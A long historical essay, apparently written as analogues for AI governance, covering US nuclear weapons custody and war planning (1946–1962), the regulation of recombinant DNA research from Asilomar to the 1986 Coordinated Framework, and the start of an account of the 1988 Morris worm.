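Congress also had to replace the army's wartime bomb project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of atomic weapons to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians. American governments had long used commissions to regulate railways and, more recently, stock exchanges, but this one held weapons. The military kept the aircraft, and only the president could direct the Commission to hand over bombs.

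Neither side had a weapon it could use at short notice. In April 1947 Truman learned that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. The number was so secret that officials left it blank in the written report, and Lilienthal, by then the Commission's chairman, told the president aloud. This account comes from the Pentagon's own record of the dispute, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

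The military's main argument was unity of command. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the joint military organisation for atomic weapons, wanted a single chain of authority from the president to the units that would fight. He also thought that men could rely on a weapon in battle only if they had handled, assembled and repaired it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that scientists learned how to improve them by inspecting them. Lilienthal added, correctly, that the military had no experience of storing or maintaining bombs, though this was partly a result of the civilian custody he was defending.

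The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin on 24 June 1948, and Truman sent B-29s to Britain and West Germany. The atomic bombs stayed in the United States, and these B-29s could not have carried them. According to the historian David Rosenberg, the stockpile that summer was about 50 bombs, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each one. Only about 30 bombers had been modified to carry them, and all were based in New Mexico.

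On 21 July Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, and Forrestal wrote in his diary that the president did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Truman's formal reply in August gave more administrative reasons, including the close connection between custody and weapons research. In September the National Security Council adopted a paper, NSC-30, which instructed the armed forces to plan for the use of atomic weapons but left the decision to the president. It did not state when he would use them, so the air force had to base its war plans on bombs it might never receive.

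The Commission and the military worked around the problem by rehearsing an emergency transfer and training more military technicians. By 1950 soldiers, sailors and airmen were doing most of the maintenance under the Commission's supervision, although the law still required civilian custody. One permanent storage site, code-named Baker, had 11 Commission staff and about 500 military personnel, according to the Pentagon's custody history.

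### The Dayton exercise

The bomber crews were not ready either. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which the air force had set up in 1946 for long-range bombing, had been training its airmen to do each other's jobs. The aviator Charles Lindbergh inspected SAC in 1948 and reported that crews were not proficient enough at their own jobs. Curtis LeMay, who had directed the fire-bombing of Japanese cities, took over SAC that October.

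In January 1949 LeMay ordered the whole command to simulate an attack on Dayton, Ohio. The crews had to fly at 30,000 feet, as they would in a war, and aim by radar. Until then they had practised at lower altitudes against reflectors much easier to see on radar than a factory in a city. LeMay gave them photographs of Dayton from 1938, because their pictures of Soviet cities were often just as old. There were thunderstorms on the night of the exercise, many aircraft had mechanical trouble, and radar sets failed at high altitude. LeMay recalled that not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed. Crews who reached Dayton typically missed by one to two miles, and at the larger distance a strongly built factory could have survived a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The RAF had discovered a similar failure only in the second year of a war, when Butt examined its photographs.

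LeMay brought one bomb group at a time up to full strength, starting with the only one equipped for atomic weapons. He stopped training men in each other's jobs, set up a school for the best crews, and had a standard procedure written for each task. Crews practised bombing runs on American cities while ground radar stations scored them. From late 1949 he could promote members of the best crews on the spot, and they lost the extra rank if their results slipped. Holley thought armed forces usually lacked a working way to turn experience into teaching, and LeMay's changes came close to providing one. They also fit Rosen's theory that officers change when promotion depends on the new skill, although LeMay's incentives worked within a few years rather than a generation.

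The Dayton exercise tested only whether crews could hit a target. In 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied whether bombing would win a war, using a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or its armies to stop advancing in Europe. It still favoured early use of the bomb, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

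### How the armed forces acquired the bombs

Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, or capsule, so presidents could give the military custody of the rest of the bomb without it. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman let the military store bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. In 1951 he transferred a small number of complete weapons to the air force. In 1953 Eisenhower approved deploying capsules to match the incomplete bombs on Guam, on carriers and at other sites where the United States needed no other government's consent.

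In 1955 Eisenhower made an exception for bombs with a yield above 600 kilotons, about 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. These stayed in civilian custody even at military bases, so the Commission had to send custodians to live there. This could slow the military down, because a crew that loaded a bomb before the transfer order arrived had to unload it to insert the capsule. A civilian's presence on an ammunition ship might also reveal its cargo. The custodians relied on military communications to learn when to hand over the bombs, and a practice alert in June 1955 had already exposed serious delays in authorising and reporting transfers.

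In 1956 Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of finished weapons when a senior commander declared a defence emergency. He also gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. The Commission, whose purpose was to keep the weapons in civilian hands, began to appoint military officers as its custodians, first for weapons in transit and, from 1957, at all the dispersed sites.

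Custodians had been able to keep a bomb incomplete by locking up its nuclear capsule. New "sealed-pit" weapons had the nuclear material permanently inside, which removed the remaining reason for civilian custody. In February 1959, with the stockpile approaching 12,000 weapons, Eisenhower gave the military custody of every dispersed weapon and left the Commission with only a reserve. Wainstein and colleagues write that officials defended civilian custody rigidly and then relaxed it "with surprising speed". The president's exclusive right to order an attack survived much better than civilian custody, although Eisenhower had delegated part of it in advance.

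### From service target lists to one war plan

Until 1949 the planned size of the stockpile depended on how many bombs the factories could make. After that the military increasingly based it on the number of targets, which each service estimated differently. In congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, the army's General James Gavin said his service needed a total of 151,000 weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. He thought a field army might use 423 in a day of intense fighting.

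Strategic Air Command (SAC), the navy and the commanders in Europe and the Pacific all planned their own attacks, and often chose the same targets. Coordination conferences failed to prevent this duplication, as Burr (2004) explains in *The Creation of SIOP-62*. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a single target list and a single plan, and suggested that SAC's commander write them. The air force agreed, partly on the grounds that SAC had the necessary computers, though the navy later found that computers did less than 5 per cent of SAC's targeting work. The navy also feared that SAC would gain control of the new Polaris missile submarines.

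Eisenhower settled the dispute in August 1960. A joint staff would write the plan at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, with SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, as its director. The first joint plan for nuclear war was therefore largely the work of one command's staff, using that command's methods. Its name was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, and it took effect on 1 April 1961. Burr gives these figures for its two main forms:

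| Attack | Weapons | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole force, striking first on warning of a Soviet attack | over 3,200 | 1,060 |
| Force on alert, retaliating | 1,706 | 725 |

The targets included at least 130 cities in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The journalist Fred Kaplan, working from navy files, reported estimates of 175 million deaths from the alert force and 285 million from the whole force. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives another estimate for American war plans, which also includes 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths.

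Much of the excess came from the required level of certainty. Suppose that each weapon has an independent chance *p* of destroying its target. All *n* weapons fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the number needed for an overall chance *P* of success is

n = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p).

Raising *P* from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number of weapons, because log 0.01 is twice log 0.1. Lowering it from 90 to 70 per cent cuts the number almost in half. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, gave Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, the same proportions in February 1961.

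For about 200 of the most important aim points, the planners wanted 97 per cent assurance that a weapon would arrive. A progress report from October 1960 gave delivery vehicles a 74.5 per cent chance of reaching their targets. If the chances are independent, two weapons give 93.5 per cent assurance and three give 98.3 per cent, so the planners would need three per aim point, and on average more than two would arrive. McNamara noticed this on his first visit to SAC and worried about "fantastic" fallout.

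Other critics objected to how the planners measured damage. They counted only blast, ignoring fire and radiation, and assumed that a weapon that missed its target did no damage. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, pointed out that weapons that missed would also kill many Russians and Chinese. The plan's criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons against a city like Nagasaki, which the Americans had devastated with a 22-kiloton bomb. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought the fallout could endanger Americans as well as their enemies.

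General George Decker of the army complained that the staff had assigned the available weapons without first setting precise objectives. General David Shoup of the marines asked whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting. Power reportedly hoped nobody would think of this, because it would "really screw up the plan". A retaliatory attack would hit many of the same airfields as a first strike, even if the bombers had already left.

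Some of the critics had their own interests. In 1960 and 1961 the navy was promoting "finite deterrence", a smaller force with a large role for its submarines. Submarines that could survive an attack and threaten cities were close to what Brodie had recommended in 1946. According to the National Security Archive, more powerful interests defeated the proposals. But Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, had no service to defend and reached similar conclusions. He found that the planning methods could produce overkill and unjustified demands for more weapons, though he still advised putting the plan into effect as the best available. Eisenhower said the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he left office without changing it.

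During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, proposed a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces as an alternative to the existing war plan. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memo from September 1961, summarises the proposal. The military's revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) covers its preparation. SIOP-63 offered more options, but one insider called them "five choices for massive retaliation". Its basic structure lasted until the late 1970s. The plan differed from Clarke's fantasy documents, which exist to reassure outsiders, because it was secret and crews trained to carry it out.

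### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying difficulty the "always/never" problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never explode otherwise. Many measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. Storing a bomb's nuclear capsule in a separate building protects against a rogue pilot, but it may leave the bomb useless after a surprise attack. Keeping loaded bombers on 15-minute alert allows them to take off in time, but it gives more people access to complete weapons.

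By the late 1950s the military had done much to ensure that nuclear weapons would always be ready for use. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the air force, studied what a disturbed or disobedient person with access to a weapon might do. They recommended that no one should be able to arm a weapon alone, and suggested combination locks. The air force then adopted what is now called the two-person rule. Two authorised people must be present at any task involving a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In missile control centres, two officers had to act together to launch. The rule did not suit single-seat fighters, some of which carried nuclear rockets for use against bombers.

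Another gap appeared in Europe, between American custody law and NATO's wish to have allied aircraft ready to use American bombs. The law required the United States to keep custody of the bombs, which officials interpreted to mean that nobody could take one without using force. By early 1960 some allied squadrons kept two aircraft on 15-minute alert, and commanders could authorise crews to store bombs on them. According to the Pentagon's custody history, Chet Holifield, a congressman on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, accepted that a guard could keep custody of an aircraft on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up".

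Members of the committee toured the European sites late in 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew later described seeing allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The soldier had no good way to stop a pilot, and might have been reluctant to shoot an ally. Agnew asked engineers at the Sandia laboratory about a lock, and found that they already had a suitable coded switch. This fits Cohen, March and Olsen's account of organizations, in which a solution can exist before anyone connects it to a problem.

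The device became known as a permissive action link. It is a coded switch that keeps a weapon's arming circuit open until someone enters the right code. Without the code, a person who has the entire bomb can't set off a nuclear explosion in the normal way. The code again let somebody else keep something the weapon needed, as the removable capsule once had, and it could reach a base by radio much faster than a capsule could by air.

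Some officers worried that coded locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, would disable a weapon in war if a code was lost or a switch failed. In June 1962 President Kennedy nevertheless ordered the locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Other forces accepted them more slowly, and the navy relied for decades on procedures aboard its missile submarines instead. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros for years so that the codes could not delay a launch. The air force has denied this.

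### Whether the arrangements worked

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and far fewer countries have built one than officials feared in the 1960s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts both among the clear successes of nuclear governance. They are weaker evidence that the arrangements of 1945 to 1962 worked, because the limited spread of the bomb owes much to later treaties and other countries' decisions, and nobody ever had to carry out the SIOP-62 war plan.

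The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion is better evidence that the safeguards worked, but 17 years is a short test. If the chance of such an explosion had been 5 per cent a year, the country would have had a chance of 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent, of getting through the period without one, so the same record could also have come from a quite dangerous system.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied near-accidents at Strategic Air Command (SAC). He treated SAC as a hard test for pessimists about safety, because it was disciplined, well funded and had many backup systems. He still found many dangerous incidents, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At a base in Minnesota, a sentry shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault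 turned this alarm into the signal for take-off, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving out and flashing his headlights. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. Their radar normally tracked satellites, but the air force had hurriedly turned it towards Cuba. The operators had been running a test tape of an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon.

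Somebody caught every one of these mistakes, and in some cases an engineered safeguard also worked. When a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through several steps towards detonation, and a Sandia engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented the explosion. But Sagan found that some of the incidents started in safety and warning systems themselves, so adding more of these systems was not always a remedy. He also found that officers had reasons to hide or play down failures, which made it harder to learn from them.

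Sagan's evidence shows that good outcomes sometimes depended on an alert officer or one working part, though it does not show that an accidental war was likely. It also shows the limits of the new locks, since a coded switch can stop a thief or a disobedient pilot but not a president who sends the right code because of a false warning. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018) points out that the war plan made such warnings more dangerous because it kept missiles on high alert and included an option to strike first.

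## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary pause to rules built on grants and old statutes, 1973 to 1986

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from unrelated organisms and grow them in bacteria. Some of them worried that they might create a new disease, and in 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued detailed safety rules that bound only the scientists it funded. The rules did not cover companies. From 1986 the federal government regulated their products under existing laws on plant pests, pesticides, chemicals and drugs.

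### Why the researchers raised the alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from different sources. The method depends on restriction enzymes, which bacteria make to cut DNA at particular short sequences. Many of these cuts leave "sticky" ends that pair with any other end the same enzyme has cut. A researcher cuts DNA from two organisms, mixes the fragments and seals the joins with a second enzyme. One fragment is the vector, often a plasmid, which is a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The researcher puts the combined molecule into a host cell, which copies the foreign gene along with its own DNA as it multiplies.

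This gave biologists a cheap way to make large amounts of a single gene, and it might one day let them use bacteria to make human proteins such as insulin. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. It had been studied so widely that, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, it was arguably the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a gene that escaped in *E. coli* might spread.

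Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already faced this objection. In 1971 his laboratory planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, called to protest, and Berg shelved the plan. Early polio vaccines had accidentally exposed millions of people to SV40 without apparent harm, but nobody knew what its genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

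At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method of recombining DNA that he and Stanley Cohen had developed. Attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a study of the hazards. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, signed the letter, and *Science* published it that September. Kornberg, a biochemist at Leicester in England, told Berg that the letter had impressed him so much that he had taken it to two committees (Kornberg 1974).

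### A pause without a policeman

The Academy asked Berg to lead the study, and his group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. On 26 July, *Science* published a letter from eleven scientists, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not have in nature. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories asked only that scientists think carefully before inserting other animal DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

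Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". It probably helped that few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and that several of the people able to do them had signed the letter. Cohen, who supplied other researchers with the main plasmid, had also been asking them to promise not to use it for the most worrying combinations.

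The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, including 52 scientists from 15 other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The lawyers warned the scientists that if they were not careful, "there would be others who would step in", as the legal scholar Alexander Capron recalled in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

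The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, as long as the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary hygiene to sealed laboratories. The participants still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs. They also noted that molecular biologists rarely studied how bacteria spread or infect people and would need help from scientists who did.

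NIH's advisory committee met in San Francisco immediately afterwards and spent the rest of the year turning this statement into rules. Most people who wrote in about its July draft thought it too lax. In December the members compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. In their introduction, which NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reprints, they conceded that the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. Federal law normally required him to complete an environmental review first, but he decided that waiting months without rules would make an escape more likely.

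### Matching an experiment to its containment

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, at one of four levels:

- P1 meant good ordinary practice, such as disinfecting waste.
- P2 added restrictions on access and special cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air.
- P3 also kept the laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed inwards.
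- P4 required an isolated laboratory with airlocks, showers, and treatment of all air and waste before it left.

Little of this was new. The four levels approximated those that the Center for Disease Control used for known germs and the National Cancer Institute used for cancer viruses. Much of the equipment and experience behind them came from Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army developed biological weapons from 1943 until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. Several hundred people there caught infections from their work. Arnold Wedum, the safety director, investigated the causes and promoted sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air and inward airflow. The cancer institute later took over part of the site, and in 1976 NIH considered lending its high-containment laboratories there to recombinant DNA researchers.

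These methods assumed that doctors already knew how dangerous a germ was. Nobody had seen a recombinant organism make anyone ill, so the committee ranked experiments by the source of the DNA instead. Members assumed that genes from animals closely related to humans were more likely to produce proteins that would act on the human body, and that tissue from those animals was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people.

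Biological containment relied on hosts and vectors that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 systems combined suitable vectors with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and that does not usually settle in the human gut. In an EK2 system, no more than one host cell in 100 million could survive outside special laboratory conditions with a test gene on the vector intact. EK3 systems had to meet the same standard in animals, including humans or other primates, as well as in laboratory tests.

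Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, gives the required pairs. For "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA, they included:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
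| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |

Suppose a researcher wanted to clone a gene from a chicken. A shotgun experiment would need P3 and EK2, because the mixture of DNA fragments might contain an unknown virus. If she first purified the fragment she wanted to 99 per cent and showed that it had no harmful genes, she could lower one of the two levels by a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she began with the mixture and later isolated and thoroughly tested a harmless clone, she could continue at P2 and EK1.

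The EK2 standard was strict for a small spill but much less so for a large one. A laboratory accident might release 1,000 bacteria, and the expected number of survivors would be

1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00001,

or one survivor in 100,000 such accidents. Ten litres of dense culture contain about 10¹³ bacteria, and at the same rate 100,000 would survive. The guidelines prohibited cultures of more than ten litres if the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless NIH granted an exception.

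### A bacterium made to order

Nobody at Asilomar had a host that met the later EK2 standard. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, proposed turning the standard laboratory strain into a mutant that would destroy itself if it escaped, and volunteered to make it.

Curtiss removed the strain's ability to make diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall, so that it would burst if it grew without the chemical. His early mutants could survive the shortage by making a slime that held the cell together, so he blocked slime production as well. He also made the strain unable to copy its DNA without thymine or a related compound, and sensitive to bile, which it would meet in the gut. He named it χ1776 for the approaching bicentenary of American independence.

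Bacteria can recover from a single mutation by mutating back, so in his patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, Curtiss favoured deleting genes outright or damaging the same function twice. DP50, a less disabled strain, had only one of the two defects that prevented χ1776 from making diaminopimelic acid. *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS* reports that when researchers gave germ-free animals more than ten million DP50 bacteria, some of the bacteria regained the ability to make the acid and colonised the gut. χ1776, which had both defects, did not survive passage through germ-free rats.

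By January 1977 NIH had certified χ1776 for EK2 experiments with two plasmids. The guidelines had in effect prolonged the pause for many experiments with animal DNA until a suitable system existed. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, and NIH's later *Appendix I. Biological Containment* lists only EK1 and EK2 for K-12. Researchers found χ1776 awkward to grow, and according to *Safety by design*, a review of biosafety in synthetic genomics, they eventually replaced it with easier strains. Many common laboratory strains still have similar, milder weaknesses.

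### Rules attached to grants

NIH was a research agency without general power to regulate laboratories, so it made following the guidelines a condition of its funding. A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment, and the university had to set up a biohazards committee to certify the facilities. The panels of scientists who already judged the merit of applications also checked the proposed safety levels. Within months, NIH had a national inspection system on paper, although it depended largely on scientists and universities to report on themselves.

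The weakness in NIH's oversight soon became obvious. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. NIH did not discover the breach through its own checks. It could still punish people it caught, and in 1981 it withdrew funding from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without approval.

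Other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, applied the guidelines to their own grantees. Companies did not have to follow them. Singer expected most to comply voluntarily, and many later submitted their plans to NIH. But two months before the guidelines appeared, Boyer had co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the new technique.

### A citizens' board in Cambridge

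Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an old, ant-infested biology building. Some of its biologists objected, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day Fredrickson issued his guidelines. In July the city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 and P4 experiments while a board of residents examined the risks.

Daniel Hayes, who ran a heating-oil business and had once been mayor, chaired the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its other members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a university teacher of environmental policy. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They met for about 100 hours and made scientists from each side of the debate question one another in a mock trial.

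In January 1977 the board, eight residents who had studied the subject for a few months, recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules. It proposed adding closer monitoring of the bacteria and a city committee to oversee the work. In February the council passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, including those of private companies, which the NIH rules did not cover. Companies still came to the city, including Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, which opened laboratories there in the early 1980s.

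Congress did not pass a comparable national law. In March 1977, a committee of all the federal agencies that performed, funded or regulated the research concluded that no existing law covered all of it and recommended a new one (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission with a majority of non-scientists. Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave regulation with the health department and to limit what cities and states could add. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

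Scientists had lobbied hard against both the commission and the patchwork of local rules. They also had new evidence from Cohen and a colleague, Shing Chang, who reported that living *E. coli* cells could join pieces of foreign DNA. This suggested that similar recombination had long occurred in nature, but Cohen had treated the bacteria to make them take up DNA, so the result did not show how often it happened in the wild. Kennedy nevertheless withdrew his support for his own bill in September, and the pressure for legislation faded.

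### Why the rules became lighter

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign genes would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. A dangerous gut bacterium needs many traits working together, and K-12 had lost several of them. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss had also come to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless after his long attempt to make the strain safer, and he called for lighter containment. That year biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out. A random fragment of animal DNA was therefore much less likely to produce a working protein than the committee had feared.

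The Berg letter had asked for direct tests of the risk, but these took longer. Researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and fed or injected the living bacteria into mice. The mice did not catch the virus from bacteria that carried its DNA in a plasmid. The results appeared in 1979, after NIH published the first major relaxation of its guidelines in December 1978. That revision exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment for many others. At the same time, the government gave non-scientists more seats on the advisory committee. Today most experiments with *E. coli* K-12 are exempt, according to the University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines*.

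The guidelines were easy to relax, as Collingridge would have recommended, because NIH had promised to review them at least once a year and could amend them without Congress. A commission with its own staff and statute, like the one Kennedy wanted, would have been harder to scale back. Evidence from 1977 onwards suggests that most of the experiments the early rules restricted would have been harmless, so the absence of any known outbreak does not show that the rules worked.

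### Old laws for new organisms

The 1976 guidelines had banned any deliberate release of recombinant organisms outdoors, but NIH later allowed exceptions. In 1983 it approved a plan by Steven Lindow and Nicholas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, to spray potato plants with bacteria from which they had deleted a gene. The natural form of the bacterium helps frost form on leaves, and they hoped the altered form would displace it. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the trial because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. A company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, was planning a similar trial, over which NIH had no authority.

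The Reagan administration wanted to reassure the public without creating a new regulator. In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among agencies according to use. It rested on the view that existing laws were mostly sufficient, although the federal committee of 1977 had found gaps in them.

Drug law fitted best, since the Food and Drug Administration could test the finished protein much like any other medicine and had already approved human insulin from bacteria in 1982. Regulators had to interpret the other laws more imaginatively. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated the frost bacteria as a pesticide, reasoning that the natural bacteria they displaced were a pest. For many other microbes, it used the Toxic Substances Control Act, a law about industrial chemicals, and classified a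 living organism as a "chemical substance". Under the framework, such an organism generally counted as new if it combined genes from different genera.

The Department of Agriculture relied on its powers over plant pests. Early genetic engineers often used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry genes into crops, so the department could regulate the crops as possible pests. But a developer could instead shoot the DNA into plant cells on tiny metal particles. In 2011 the department decided that its plant-pest rules did not cover a weedkiller-resistant grass made this way, because the grass contained no DNA from a plant pest. It had taken 25 years to become plain that the department's authority could depend on how a developer made a plant, which gave little indication of whether the plant would spread or harm other plants.

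### A model, or a way to keep control?

Asilomar is still the usual example of scientists regulating themselves responsibly. One argument for this view is that the pause delayed the signatories' own research at a time when being first could make a career. They also published their doubts before anyone had been hurt, let journalists watch them argue, and accepted rules stricter than the evidence later justified. The Cambridge board also partly supports them, because its members were outsiders who examined the laboratory risks at length and agreed that the work could go ahead.

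Critics argue that the scientists kept control by deciding which questions counted. The organisers limited the Asilomar conference to accidental hazards in the laboratory, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Curtiss, who was there, told Central Florida Public Media that scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work". In July 1976, 13 of the 14 members of NIH's advisory committee were scientists, although the committee itself had asked for the one who was not. NIH both promoted the research and policed it. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and eventually earned a large sum from it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is this approach to self-regulation more than any particular rule.

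The two judgements are partly compatible. The scientists handled the risk they chose to discuss with unusual care, and they also helped to defeat the bill that would have given outsiders a majority. Their choice of subject also mattered, because by the time of the conference the Soviet Union had secretly begun a programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons. Alexander Baev, a Soviet scientist who attended Asilomar, was involved in it.

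## Computer-network security: from the Morris worm to US Cyber Command, 1988 to today

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program now known as the Morris worm began to copy itself across the Internet. The network then connected about 60,000 machines, most of them at universities and research laboratories, and nobody was in charge of its security. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up a small team to coordinate responses to emergencies, and other organisations around the world set up similar teams. In 2008, malicious software got into the US military's classified networks. The Pentagon then merged two existing units into a new command, US Cyber Command, and gave it to the general who already ran the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Officials intended the double job to be temporary, but one officer still held both posts in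 September 2026.

### The night of the worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written the program. Many specialists call it a worm because it spread without help from users. It got into computers through easily guessed passwords and flaws in common software. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many had no capacity left for anything else.

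The researchers and students who looked after these computers, often part-time, noticed the worm. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reconstructed the events in *Computer Security* (1989). By its account, the first reports came from several sites at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, and by early Thursday the worm had reached most of the country's major research centres. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) quotes an email that a student at Berkeley wrote that night: "We are currently under attack."

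Programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) captured copies of the worm and began analysing them. Eugene Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) dates Berkeley's first instructions for stopping it to 5 a.m. on Thursday. By that evening his colleagues at Purdue had published another simple method, and most sites were clear by Friday night. On 8 November the NSA's computer security centre held a meeting to review the response. Those present concluded that university experts had done most of the work and government staff only a small part.

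No procedure existed for an emergency like the Morris worm, and users did not know whom to tell. Many sites had disconnected from the network, so users telephoned and faxed each other. The Defense Department unplugged its Internet gateways, according to Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*. Disconnecting kept clean machines safe, but the instructions for repairing infected ones were sent over the same network.

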